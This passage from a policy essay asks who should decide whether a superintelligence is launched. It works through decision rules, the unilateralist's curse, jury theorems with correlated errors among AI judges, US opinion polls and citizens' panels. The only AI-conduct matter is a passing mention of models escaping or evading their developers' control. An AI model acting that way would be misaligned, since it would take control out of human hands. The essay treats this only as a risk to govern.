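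Amodei proposed a partial remedy in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not anyone else did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5. This did not break its commitment, which was only to admit evaluators.

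Embedded evaluators could make it harder for a company to overlook or conceal a bad test result. They would be more useful if they could publish their findings without the company's permission and the company could not fire them for doing so. Even then, as Landemore and Tang object, the evaluators would be applying limits the company had chosen.

The White House brought more companies into a similar arrangement on 29 September, when Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) noted that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump had said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence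 Force". The public has some indirect control because Clayton reports to an elected president, but the accord gives Clayton no legal power to punish a company that ignores its auditor.

### Slow legislatures and determined rivals

Developers reply that somebody has to act before legislators do. OpenAI could stop a training run at once, whereas a legislature might need a year to agree on a definition of one. This is a good argument for letting developers halt their work in an emergency without waiting for approval, but a public authority may still write the safety rules and investigate afterwards. Recent state AI laws also show that legislatures can act when enough of their members want to.

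The developers also reply that stopping would only give the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic's revised policy reflects this by considering how far ahead the company is. Some rivals do see less need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the head of Meta thought an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his own company had delayed a model.

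Whether the reply works depends on what the careful company's participation changes. Suppose its superintelligence would carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and a rival's would carry 10 per cent. If the careful company can finish early and prevent the rival's launch, it cuts the danger from 10 per cent to 5. If both launch and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5 per cent,

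which is worse than if the careful company had stayed out. It may also make its rival hurry. Every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one, and none is well placed to judge that about itself.

Even where the reply is right, it does not show that companies should choose the limits. A law that applied to all American developers would remove their fear of losing to a domestic rival, though not their fear of losing to a Chinese one.

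The Manhattan Project's leaders also believed that a rival would go ahead. They feared a German bomb, but Nautilus explains that Germany's scientists doubted they could build one in time to affect the war, and Germany never seriously committed to a programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. Nearly all his colleagues stayed and tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

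## How many people should have to agree

Joseph Rotblat needed nobody's agreement to leave the Manhattan Project, but his leaving did not stop it. He had not needed anyone's agreement to help set a bomb programme going, either. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, find it plausible that other physicists had noticed the same thing and also kept quiet. If so, one physicist's change of mind was enough to set the project going, even though the others had stayed silent.

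A decision rule sets how many people must agree before something happens. Under the loosest rule any one person may act, and under the strictest everyone must agree, so each person holds a veto. Frontier developers now work under something close to the loosest rule. If any one of five companies may launch a superintelligence, a pause lasts only as long as all five observe it, so each company can veto waiting. Keeping the current arrangement is therefore also a choice of rule, one that requires far more agreement to wait than to go ahead.

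### The price of agreement

The economists Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), asked which decision rule a self-interested person would choose for her group before knowing what it would have to decide. Their theory leans libertarian. They counted a tax that others vote to impose on someone as the same kind of cost as soot from a neighbour's chimney, because she agreed to neither.

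Such a person would weigh two costs. The external cost is the harm that other people's decisions may do to her. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity because she would block anything that harmed her. The decision cost is the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, and it rises with the number who must agree. She should choose the rule that minimizes the sum of the two.

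Suppose the group has 100 members and *n* of them must agree. Let the external cost be 2(100 − *n*) and the decision cost *n*²/50, so that the total is

2(100 − *n*) + *n*²/50.

Requiring one more person's agreement saves 2 units of external cost and adds about *n*/25 units of decision cost. The saving equals the added cost at *n* = 50, where the total cost is lowest, at 150. The total would be about 198 if any one member could act for the group, and 200 if all had to agree. If the group's decisions could do her twice as much harm, the external cost would be 4(100 − *n*). The saving would then equal the added cost at *n* = 100, so she would want unanimity.

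The first answer came out as half the group only because of the numbers used in the example. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a majority and thought 51 per cent hardly preferable to 49. In their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they distinguish decisions that change people's established rights over themselves and their property. Such decisions could harm someone so badly that she would rationally insist on near-unanimous agreement. Their example is a zoning board that may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it lets an owner use land in a new way.

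A developer can use this argument against a ban, which would change what it may do with its own computers, but bystanders have a better claim to use it against a launch, which might kill them. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that full protection from other people's actions requires unanimity for all decisions, "public and private". They also thought that letting any one member act for the whole group would be worse than leaving everyone to their private affairs, because property law limits what neighbours can do to each other. A company that launched a superintelligence would in effect be acting for the whole group, and the effects would not stop at any property boundary. On this theory, launching should require much wider agreement than forbidding a launch, because a ban would deprive the developer of a profitable project while a launch might kill bystanders.

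It also gives the makers of ordinary software a good argument against collective control. A collective decision is worth having only if it costs people less than private choice does. In the first example, if private choice costs each member 160 units, a rule that requires between 28 and 72 people to agree is an improvement, and any other rule makes things worse. If private choice costs only 140, no rule is worth having. The same is probably true of a translation app.

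The formula leaves out a further problem with unanimity. When everyone must consent, each member can hold out for large concessions, and Buchanan and Tullock thought the cost of such bargaining might approach infinity in a large group. A crude way to include this is to add 100/(101 − *n*) to the decision cost, a term that stays small until only a few people are left to persuade. With it, the best rule in the high-stakes case drops from 100 people to 87. High stakes for other people therefore favour wide agreement, but in a large group they do not favour giving everyone a veto.

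Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people choose the rule without knowing which side they will later be on, and that nobody belongs to a permanent minority, so each person can expect to win some votes and lose others. With AI, most people already know their side. OpenAI will not be a bystander, and the seriously ill woman knows she wants an early launch. People who know their side will judge a rule by whether it gives them the result they want. Someone also has to choose the rule for choosing rules. Buchanan and Tullock set that problem aside and assumed that everyone would agree at that stage.

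### When one mistaken actor is enough

A rule that lets any one actor go ahead can cause harm even if nobody is selfish. In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, several actors each estimate how good an act would be for everyone, and each goes ahead if their estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be negative as positive. Because one actor is enough for the act to happen, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be higher when there are more actors. Harmful acts therefore happen more often when any one of many well-meaning actors can carry them out alone, a tendency called the unilateralist's curse.

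Suppose five companies could each launch a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, so the chance that at least one launches is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent.

If each of twenty companies independently has a 10 per cent chance of making the same mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 88 per cent. If five such companies had to vote and abide by the result, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is 0.9 per cent.

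The 10 per cent figure depends on how harmful the act is relative to the size of people's errors in judging it. Many actors will mistake a slightly harmful act for a good one, but almost none will make that mistake about an obviously dreadful one. If each company had only a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the system, the chance that at least one would launch it would be 5 per cent with five companies and 18 per cent with twenty. The risk of misjudgment is high with AI, because even well-informed people's estimates of the danger differ enormously.

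Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a rich Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. He reportedly said that a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have brought in rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland.

A veto produces the same problem in reverse. If five governments must all approve a good act, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as harmful, at least one will block it 41 per cent of the time. The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members with this power. National interest explains some of their vetoes, but governments also defend them as serving the common good, as the United States did in 2011 when it blocked a resolution on Israeli settlements. A treaty to pause AI development would have the same problem if it took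 effect only after every country with a leading laboratory had ratified it.

Intermediate rules trade one mistake for the other.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance a harmful act goes ahead (per cent) | Chance a good act is blocked (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 41 |

The best row depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, a majority is best as long as neither mistake is more than nine times as bad as the other. If approving a harmful proposal is more than nine times as bad as blocking a good one, the group should require four approvals, and if it is more than 729 times as bad, all five.

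Suppose a wrong launch would kill all 8 billion people, and a wrong refusal would postpone the end of all disease and ageing by a year, in which about 62 million people would die. The first mistake would lead to about 130 times as many deaths as the second, so it is best to require four of the five approvals. Someone who also counted future generations would require all five.

### Ways to lift the curse

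The actors can avoid the curse without a vote if each of them allows for it. A sensible bidder at an auction lowers her bid because she knows she will win only if everyone else values the item less. Similarly, a company about to launch should ask why no one else has done so. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, two actors should each go ahead only if their estimate of the benefit exceeds about half the typical size of their errors. With four actors, the estimate should exceed the full size. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse doesn't affect all agents, since rational ones adjust for it. But to make this adjustment, a company has to know roughly how many others are in its position and doubt its own judgement when it feels most confident.

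If all five let one of them decide, even one chosen for an arbitrary reason such as being the tallest, the chance of a harmful launch would fall from 41 per cent to 10 per cent. This gives some support to expert rule, because a single regulator with only average judgement would do better than five companies acting separately. A majority vote would do better still if the voters' errors were independent.

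Such arrangements have occasionally worked. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among the actors who could carry out the act, mainly because they are easy to identify. They recognize that this would exclude people who could have acquired the ability to act but chose not to because they thought the act was a bad idea. This objection applies strongly to AI. A researcher who considered superintelligence too dangerous to build probably did not found a company to build it, so a vote among frontier developers would leave out such people and count mostly those who had already decided that the risk was worth taking.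 Bostrom and colleagues also mention the moral case for including everyone affected, but leave the question open.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has a better record than the theory suggests. Bostrom and colleagues grant that much recognised progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, that the public might have outvoted the officials, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse partly offset this hostility. The historical record is a good reason not to require permission for every new idea or publication. It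 is weaker evidence about launching a superintelligence, because people survived the mavericks' mistakes.

### Many voters and few independent opinions

A vote among five companies would still leave everyone else out. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known mathematical argument for including them. Suppose a question has one right answer, and each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of finding it. A majority vote among 101 such voters will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among 1,001 will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Larger groups do better because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, leaving the voters' slight tendency to be right.

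The theorem also applies when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter has only a 45 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 will be right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters will lower that figure. So the theorem supports democracy only on questions where ordinary people do better than chance. On such questions, large numbers can make up for a lack of expertise. A majority of three independent experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time will be right about 90 per cent of the time, which is better than the 101 voters but worse than the 1,001.

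Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *Jury Theorems*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), points out that a secret ballot does not make voters independent. Voters who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading report, and will then tend to make the same mistake. Under more realistic assumptions, a larger group is still more reliable than a smaller one, but even a very large electorate can be no more reliable than the evidence its members share.

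Modest correlation removes most of the advantage of numbers. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth. If *γ* measures how closely their votes move together, *n* voters count for about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*).

If *γ* is 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and Condorcet's 101 voters to about nine. The majority of those 101 would then be right roughly 62 per cent of the time instead of 84.

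Shared errors also change the comparison between rules for the five companies. Suppose each company still has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous system, but half of its mistakes come from a common source, such as a faulty safety test, that misleads all five together 5 per cent of the time.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance of a harmful launch if errors are independent (per cent) | If half are shared (per cent) | If all are shared (per cent) |
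|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 28 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 5 | 10 |

When companies tend to make the same errors, the loosest rule becomes safer because there are fewer separate chances for someone to go wrong, but majority rule and unanimity become much more dangerous. If the companies share all their errors, the choice of rule no longer matters. Frontier developers hire each other's staff, read the same research and train similar models, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Requiring a sixth company's approval would therefore help less than adding an inspector who used a different test.

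Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove general versions of these results and show that rules should be stricter when wrong approvals are more harmful. They also show that unanimous approval can be a bad sign if the members' errors are more closely linked on bad proposals than on good ones. A safe system might then get a few mistaken objections, but if one examiner wrongly approved a dangerous system, the others probably would too.

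Governments might turn to AI systems for more opinions, but these often make the same mistakes too. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as fact-checking and finding bugs in code. Errors were strongly correlated even between openly available models from different families, at about 0.6 on the study's measure. Most of the improvement over simple majority voting came from setting the number of approvals according to how serious each mistake would be, and allowing for shared errors added a little more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones and did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge.

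Agreement among such systems can therefore mislead people badly. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. At a correlation of 0.2 this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 66. A minister who received a unanimous answer could not tell from the votes whether it was wrong.

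Condorcet's theorem also assumes that a question has a correct answer before anyone votes. There is a correct answer to whether a model can escape its developer's control, even if nobody knows it yet. But there may be no correct answer to whether earlier cures would justify the danger, because philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers, as Dietrich and Spiekermann note. The argument for voting on the moral question therefore has to rest on equal standing, as Waldron's does, rather than on the accuracy of large groups.

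### Profit, delay and decisions nobody can reverse

Bostrom and colleagues assume that every actor wants what is best for everyone, but AI companies also expect to profit from going ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build human-level AI and finds that the size of a shared catastrophe can have no effect on a company's decision. Suppose the first company to launch will earn $100 billion and the second $20 billion. Whoever goes first, there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each company *D* billion dollars. In billions of dollars, launching first is worth 100 − 0.05*D* and coming second is worth 20 − 0.05*D*, so launching first is worth $80 billion more whatever the value of *D*.

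If the company thinks its rival's system would carry a 10 per cent risk, coming second is worth 20 − 0.1*D*. Launching first is then better by 80 + 0.05*D*, so the worse the disaster would be, the more eager the company is to launch first. A planner acting for everyone would compare launching with not launching, and would take *D* fully into account. The company's reasoning depends on its belief that someone else will launch if it does not, and a rule binding all the companies would remove that belief.

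A vote among the companies would do less, because it cannot cancel a bias they share. If the prospect of profit raised each company's chance of approving a dangerous system from 10 to 40 per cent, a majority of five companies would approve it 32 per cent of the time, even if each judged independently. If each company's chance rose above 50 per cent, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding more companies would make a wrong verdict more likely. This is a strong reason to give votes to people who would bear the risk without sharing the profits.

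Bostrom argues, in his comparison with risky surgery, that delay also has victims, so a strict rule is not automatically the cautious one. He has since said that he would not endorse this way of counting victims all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. Still, a strict rule does less harm when people can reconsider a refusal, which they could not do after a fatal launch.

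Suppose the five companies vote once a year, and each has the same 10 per cent chance of a mistake as before, independent of the other companies and of earlier votes. A system that stays dangerous for 50 years would have about a 35 per cent chance of winning a majority at some point, or about 2 per cent if four approvals were necessary. For a safe system, the stricter rule would add only about a month to the average delay, because a wrongly rejected proposal would usually pass the following year. Around 5 million people die in a month, so this delay would be a serious loss even if superintelligence could save only some of them, but a one-in-three chance of losing everyone is much worse. The case for a strict rule is weaker if the same companies mistakenly refuse every year, because the delay could then last for decades.

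Society can also adopt a technology gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that raises productivity but may cause damage, where society learns about the danger over time. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, but firms that do not bear all the damage will not do this on their own. A government could apply this by requiring little agreement for a small trial that it could stop and much more for a general release. This would not help with a system that was dangerous as soon as someone switched it on.

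### A formal model of collective consent

The rules so far all count approvals of a single proposal. They give a mild objection the same weight as a strong one and don't account for whether a better option was available. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision, has tools for both problems. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want to apply it to every stage of AI development, beginning with whether anyone should build a system for a given use, but they don't propose a particular voting procedure.

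*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a procedure for determining which options society consents to. Each voter scores every option and marks the ones she finds acceptable. Society may consent to all of the options, several or none, and someone else later chooses among those that remain. Under this proposal, society should withhold consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it disproportionately harms a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

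A fixed threshold, such as acceptance by half the voters, addresses the first reason. Dong and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, thresholds are the only procedures that judge each option separately from the others. But a threshold cannot distinguish scattered, lukewarm objections from those of a united minority who rank the option last.

To protect such minorities, they give a group of objectors blocking power in proportion to its size. If *s* of the *n* voters all reject an option, they can block it when the share of options they all prefer to it is greater than 1 − *s*/*n*. Suppose 100 people consider ten AI policies, ranging from a permanent ban to an immediate launch. Eleven people who reject the immediate launch and rank it last can block it, because they prefer nine of the ten policies, or 90 per cent, and need more than 89. Ten people could not, because they would need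 more than 90. Another eleven who reject the permanent ban and rank it last could block that too, leaving the policies in between.

This protection can leave unpopular options standing, so Dong and colleagues compare the objectors with the people who accept the option instead of with all the voters. If 80 people accept the immediate launch, nine people who rank it last can now block it, and if only 60 accept it, seven can. Any option that more than half the voters reject fails automatically. They then compare the surviving options in pairs, so that if everyone accepts some option, any option that someone rejects drops out. Dong and colleagues prove that the combined procedure respects all three reasons for withholding consent.

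They tested the procedures on five datasets, including surveys of voters in real elections, people's priorities for kidney transplants and judgements of chatbots' answers to ethical questions. A simple majority threshold accepted an option that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 chatbot cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases. In all nine political elections, minority protection on its own accepted a candidate whom fewer than half the voters found acceptable. The adjusted version made neither mistake on any dataset. This is good evidence that the problems occur in practice, but none of the datasets concerned whether to build a technology, and some of the cases were artificial.

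Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully, and leave for later work how far their procedures encourage truthful answers. Someone who could live with an immediate launch but preferred a delay might claim to find the launch unacceptable and rank it last. If enough people did this, they could block a policy that nearly everyone would tolerate. Buchanan and Tullock's hold-outs similarly exaggerate their reluctance so that others will pay them to agree.

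Whoever draws up the list of options, such as a company, could also weaken a minority's veto without taking away anyone's vote. In the example, suppose the organisers replaced the immediate launch with ten slightly different versions of it, which the eleven objectors disliked equally. There would then be 19 policies, and the objectors would prefer only nine of them, or 47 per cent, to any version of the launch. Under the basic rule, it would now take 53 objectors to block a version.

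Strong protection can also leave a society with no option it accepts. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that if a procedure must always leave at least one option, a fifth of the voters cannot be able to block more than a fifth of the options. The adjusted version lets them block a quarter, so in a divided society every option may fail, including every form of pause. Someone would then have to decide what AI companies may do in the meantime, and under current law they could mostly continue their work.

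## What happens when the public is asked

Americans are less divided about the speed of AI. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI's development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Three years later the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a similar question. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right speed and 8 per cent too slowly.

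Other polls from September 2026 had similar results. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults, in which 55 per cent called a slowdown a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. About seven in ten had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. This may have made it easier to agree, but it cannot explain the answers from 2023. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults, found that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. They hoped for medical discoveries and thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

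Many such polls use online panels that people sign up for, and those people may not be typical of the public. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University instead had interviewers call random telephone numbers, and 74 per cent of 1,397 adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used a panel recruited by random sampling, 68 per cent thought the government had done too little and 8 per cent too much.

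The sponsors' wishes don't explain the pattern either. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to lead in AI. Eighty per cent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. But Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* adds that "AI" covers many things and its meaning shifts, so one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a weapon.

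### When the alternatives change

To find out what sort of restraint people want, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives the results of three forced choices about the most advanced AI systems.

| Choice offered | Preferred (per cent) | Not preferred (per cent) | Not sure (per cent) |
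|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78 | No regulation, 8 | 14 |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63 | No regulation, 17 | 20 |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | Standards, 66 | Ban, 21 | 13 |

A campaigner could quote the middle row as proof that most Americans want to ban more powerful AI. But anyone whose first choice is a ban should also prefer it to standards, and only 21 per cent did. So at least two-thirds of the 63 per cent did not prefer the ban once standards were available. At least

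78 + 66 − 100 = 44 per cent

preferred standards to both of the other options.

The answers are still consistent with each other. Majorities prefer standards to a ban and prefer either one to no regulation, so voters as a group have a clear ranking. Whoever writes the question can get a majority for standards or for a ban by choosing the alternative, but can't get one for leaving AI unregulated. The survey is therefore good evidence that voters want some regulation, but poor evidence that they want a ban.

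The wording of each option matters too. The ban covered systems more powerful than today's, and only until research proved them safe. The standards included guardrails to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. The unregulated option made users responsible for any illegal activity, so no option matched the view of a libertarian who wanted developers to be liable for accidents.

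In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That is close to the ban that only 21 per cent chose over standards. One reason for the gap may be that survey respondents tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, especially when they see no alternative. Another may be that "smarter than humans" describes a more distant system than "more powerful than today's". People who chose standards also did not have to say what should happen if no developer could meet them. If the 82 per cent meant what they said, most people would want development to stop in that case.

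The institute found the same effect with data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent preferred a ban. When the data centre came with safety standards and job protections, support for a ban fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent accepted it.

### Reading a poll as a mandate

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against reckless AI development, commissioned the firm Bryson Gillette to run a survey with more than two options. The firm's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 American adults who answered online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Before the main question, they read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI and rated reasons for and against developing each. The reasons against superhuman AI included human extinction, which may have made their answers to the main question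 more cautious.

In the survey, 64 per cent of respondents rejected developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That includes 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and about 34 per cent who would allow it once it was safe and controllable. Another 16 per cent accepted development under current conditions, and the rest were ambivalent or unsure. Lovely predicted that no public would choose to build such systems. The survey supports his prediction for now, but most respondents did not rule them out permanently. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported in 2023 that 63 per cent of voters thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. That opposition looked firmer, but the poll did not separate permanent from conditional refusal in the same way.

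The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the survey as showing "a clear mandate" to advance cautiously. That summarizes the numbers fairly, though a poll is not binding. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went much further in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone as opposing a race except the 5 per cent who wanted development "as quickly as possible". But that count includes people who were unsure and the roughly 11 per cent of respondents who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes. Counting the same way would put 70 per cent of Americans against a permanent ban.

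### Whom people would put in charge

People agree much less about who should decide. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the three most popular choices for both expert-level and superhuman AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. About half the respondents supported one of the two kinds of scientific organisation. Neither voters nor a citizens' assembly was among the top four choices.

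This may be support only for the kind of delegation that Dahl accepted, which voters can take back, even though it looks like support for guardianship. Gallup's respondents also preferred different groups for different tasks. Fifty-four per cent wanted the government to write rules for AI companies, and almost as many wanted the companies to write shared rules. Seventy-two per cent wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, while 37 per cent would let each company test its own systems.

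Polls that split government into several options can make industry look more popular than it is. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten favoured careful development. When asked who should oversee AI, more voters chose the technology industry (28 per cent) than state governments (26 per cent), Congress (24 per cent) or the president (11 per cent). But the three government options together drew 61 per cent, more than double the industry's share. About one voter in ten wanted no regulation at all.

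### How much power a panel has

A poll records what people think before they have heard much. Several organisations have therefore tried longer exercises, in which participants propose rules or learn about AI before answering. The best-known early example is Anthropic's 2023 consultation on Claude's principles, called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed more than 1,100 statements about how an AI model should behave and cast about 38,000 votes.

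The participants fell into two groups that agreed on most statements. Anthropic left out statements that divided the groups, including one that put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The liberal disagreement over AI therefore appeared even in an exercise about how a chatbot should behave, and the organisers made no rule on it. Participants could not reply to each other on Polis, so the exercise combined their opinions but was not designed to test whether discussion would change them.

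Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to measure what such an exercise gives the public. Their levels describe how far a company, government or other authority has handed over a decision:

- Level 0: the authority decides alone.
- Level 1: a public process gives advice, which the authority uses as it likes.
- Level 2: the process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance.
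- Level 3: the decision is binding, provided it is feasible and within the process's remit.
- Level 4: the authority commits itself in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition occurs.
- Level 5: democratic institutions also decide when and how to use such processes.

By this measure, Collective Constitutional AI just about reached level 1. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some statements and trained a research model on the result. Ovadya and colleagues say the company later used one of the clauses to train a model it released. If Anthropic had announced beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the participants' principles, the exercise could have reached level 2. A promise to adopt them would have made it level 3. Lovely's complaint that companies consult people without sharing power applies to everything below level 3.

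Meta's Community Forums are also at level 1. The 2023 forum on generative AI, organised with Stanford University, brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They read balanced briefing material, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts. Meta chose the subject of how chatbots should behave. Surveys before and after showed that participants became somewhat more favourable to AI, which counts against the idea that people become more frightened as they learn more. But the organisers also chose the briefing material, and a discussion of chatbots is weak evidence of attitudes to superintelligence. Meta did not promise to follow the participants' advice.

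In 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, the Belgian government set the question for a citizens' panel. Sixty residents chosen by lottery met over three weekends, heard from specialists and wrote recommendations on the role of AI in Europe. The panel had more time than Meta's groups and was not hosted by a company, but its conclusions were also advisory.

A process can have a lot of power without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, and Ovadya and colleagues place this power at level 4. But the Board's members are not representative of the public, and its wider policy opinions are only advice. Two of the researchers who developed the levels worked at Meta, but their assessment of the company's forums is unfavorable.

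Ovadya and colleagues agree with libertarians that users should make most choices about using AI. They think the moral case for giving a decision to the public is stronger when the decision burdens outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out. The two company exercises asked people how chatbots should behave, which by that test is the kind of decision that least needs a public process. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would take up a decision that outsiders cannot opt out of.

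### Genetic experiments in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers a better test of whether ordinary people can judge a dangerous technology. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments that federal guidelines classed as moderately risky, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that scientists might produce an incurable disease, "even a monster". After two crowded public hearings, the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments for three months and later extended the pause.

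The city manager then appointed a review board of fewer than ten residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, an engineer, a doctor and a heating-oil dealer, who chaired the board. The board spent more than 100 hours on the subject over several months. It questioned scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and held a debate in the style of a trial, with its members as the jury.

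In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under conditions stricter than the federal ones. It wanted the universities to monitor laboratory workers' health and check the purity of their bacteria, and a city committee to oversee the work. The council turned the advice into law the following month and banned experiments in the highest risk class. The research had been delayed for about seven months.

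The board could only advise, but it advised an elected council that could bind Harvard. That is the main difference from Collective Constitutional AI, where the participants advised the company whose conduct was in question. The board also defended the residents' right to decide, writing that such choices "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment."

Later assessments have mostly been favourable. The feared epidemics never came, federal officials relaxed their own rules within a few years, and Cambridge became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology. Admirers argue that clear local rules reassured companies as well as residents, though the two great universities nearby probably did more to attract companies. Because the danger turned out to be small, a critic can argue that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. But nobody could be sure in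 1977 that the danger was small, and the safeguards placed little burden on the universities.

The city's narrow question helped the board, which had to decide only whether the experiments threatened residents' health and left aside whether scientists should alter genes at all. The board could also start from federal guidelines that biologists had already worked out. A board reviewing the training of a superintelligence would have no equally settled precautions to tighten.

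### A finished power station in Austria

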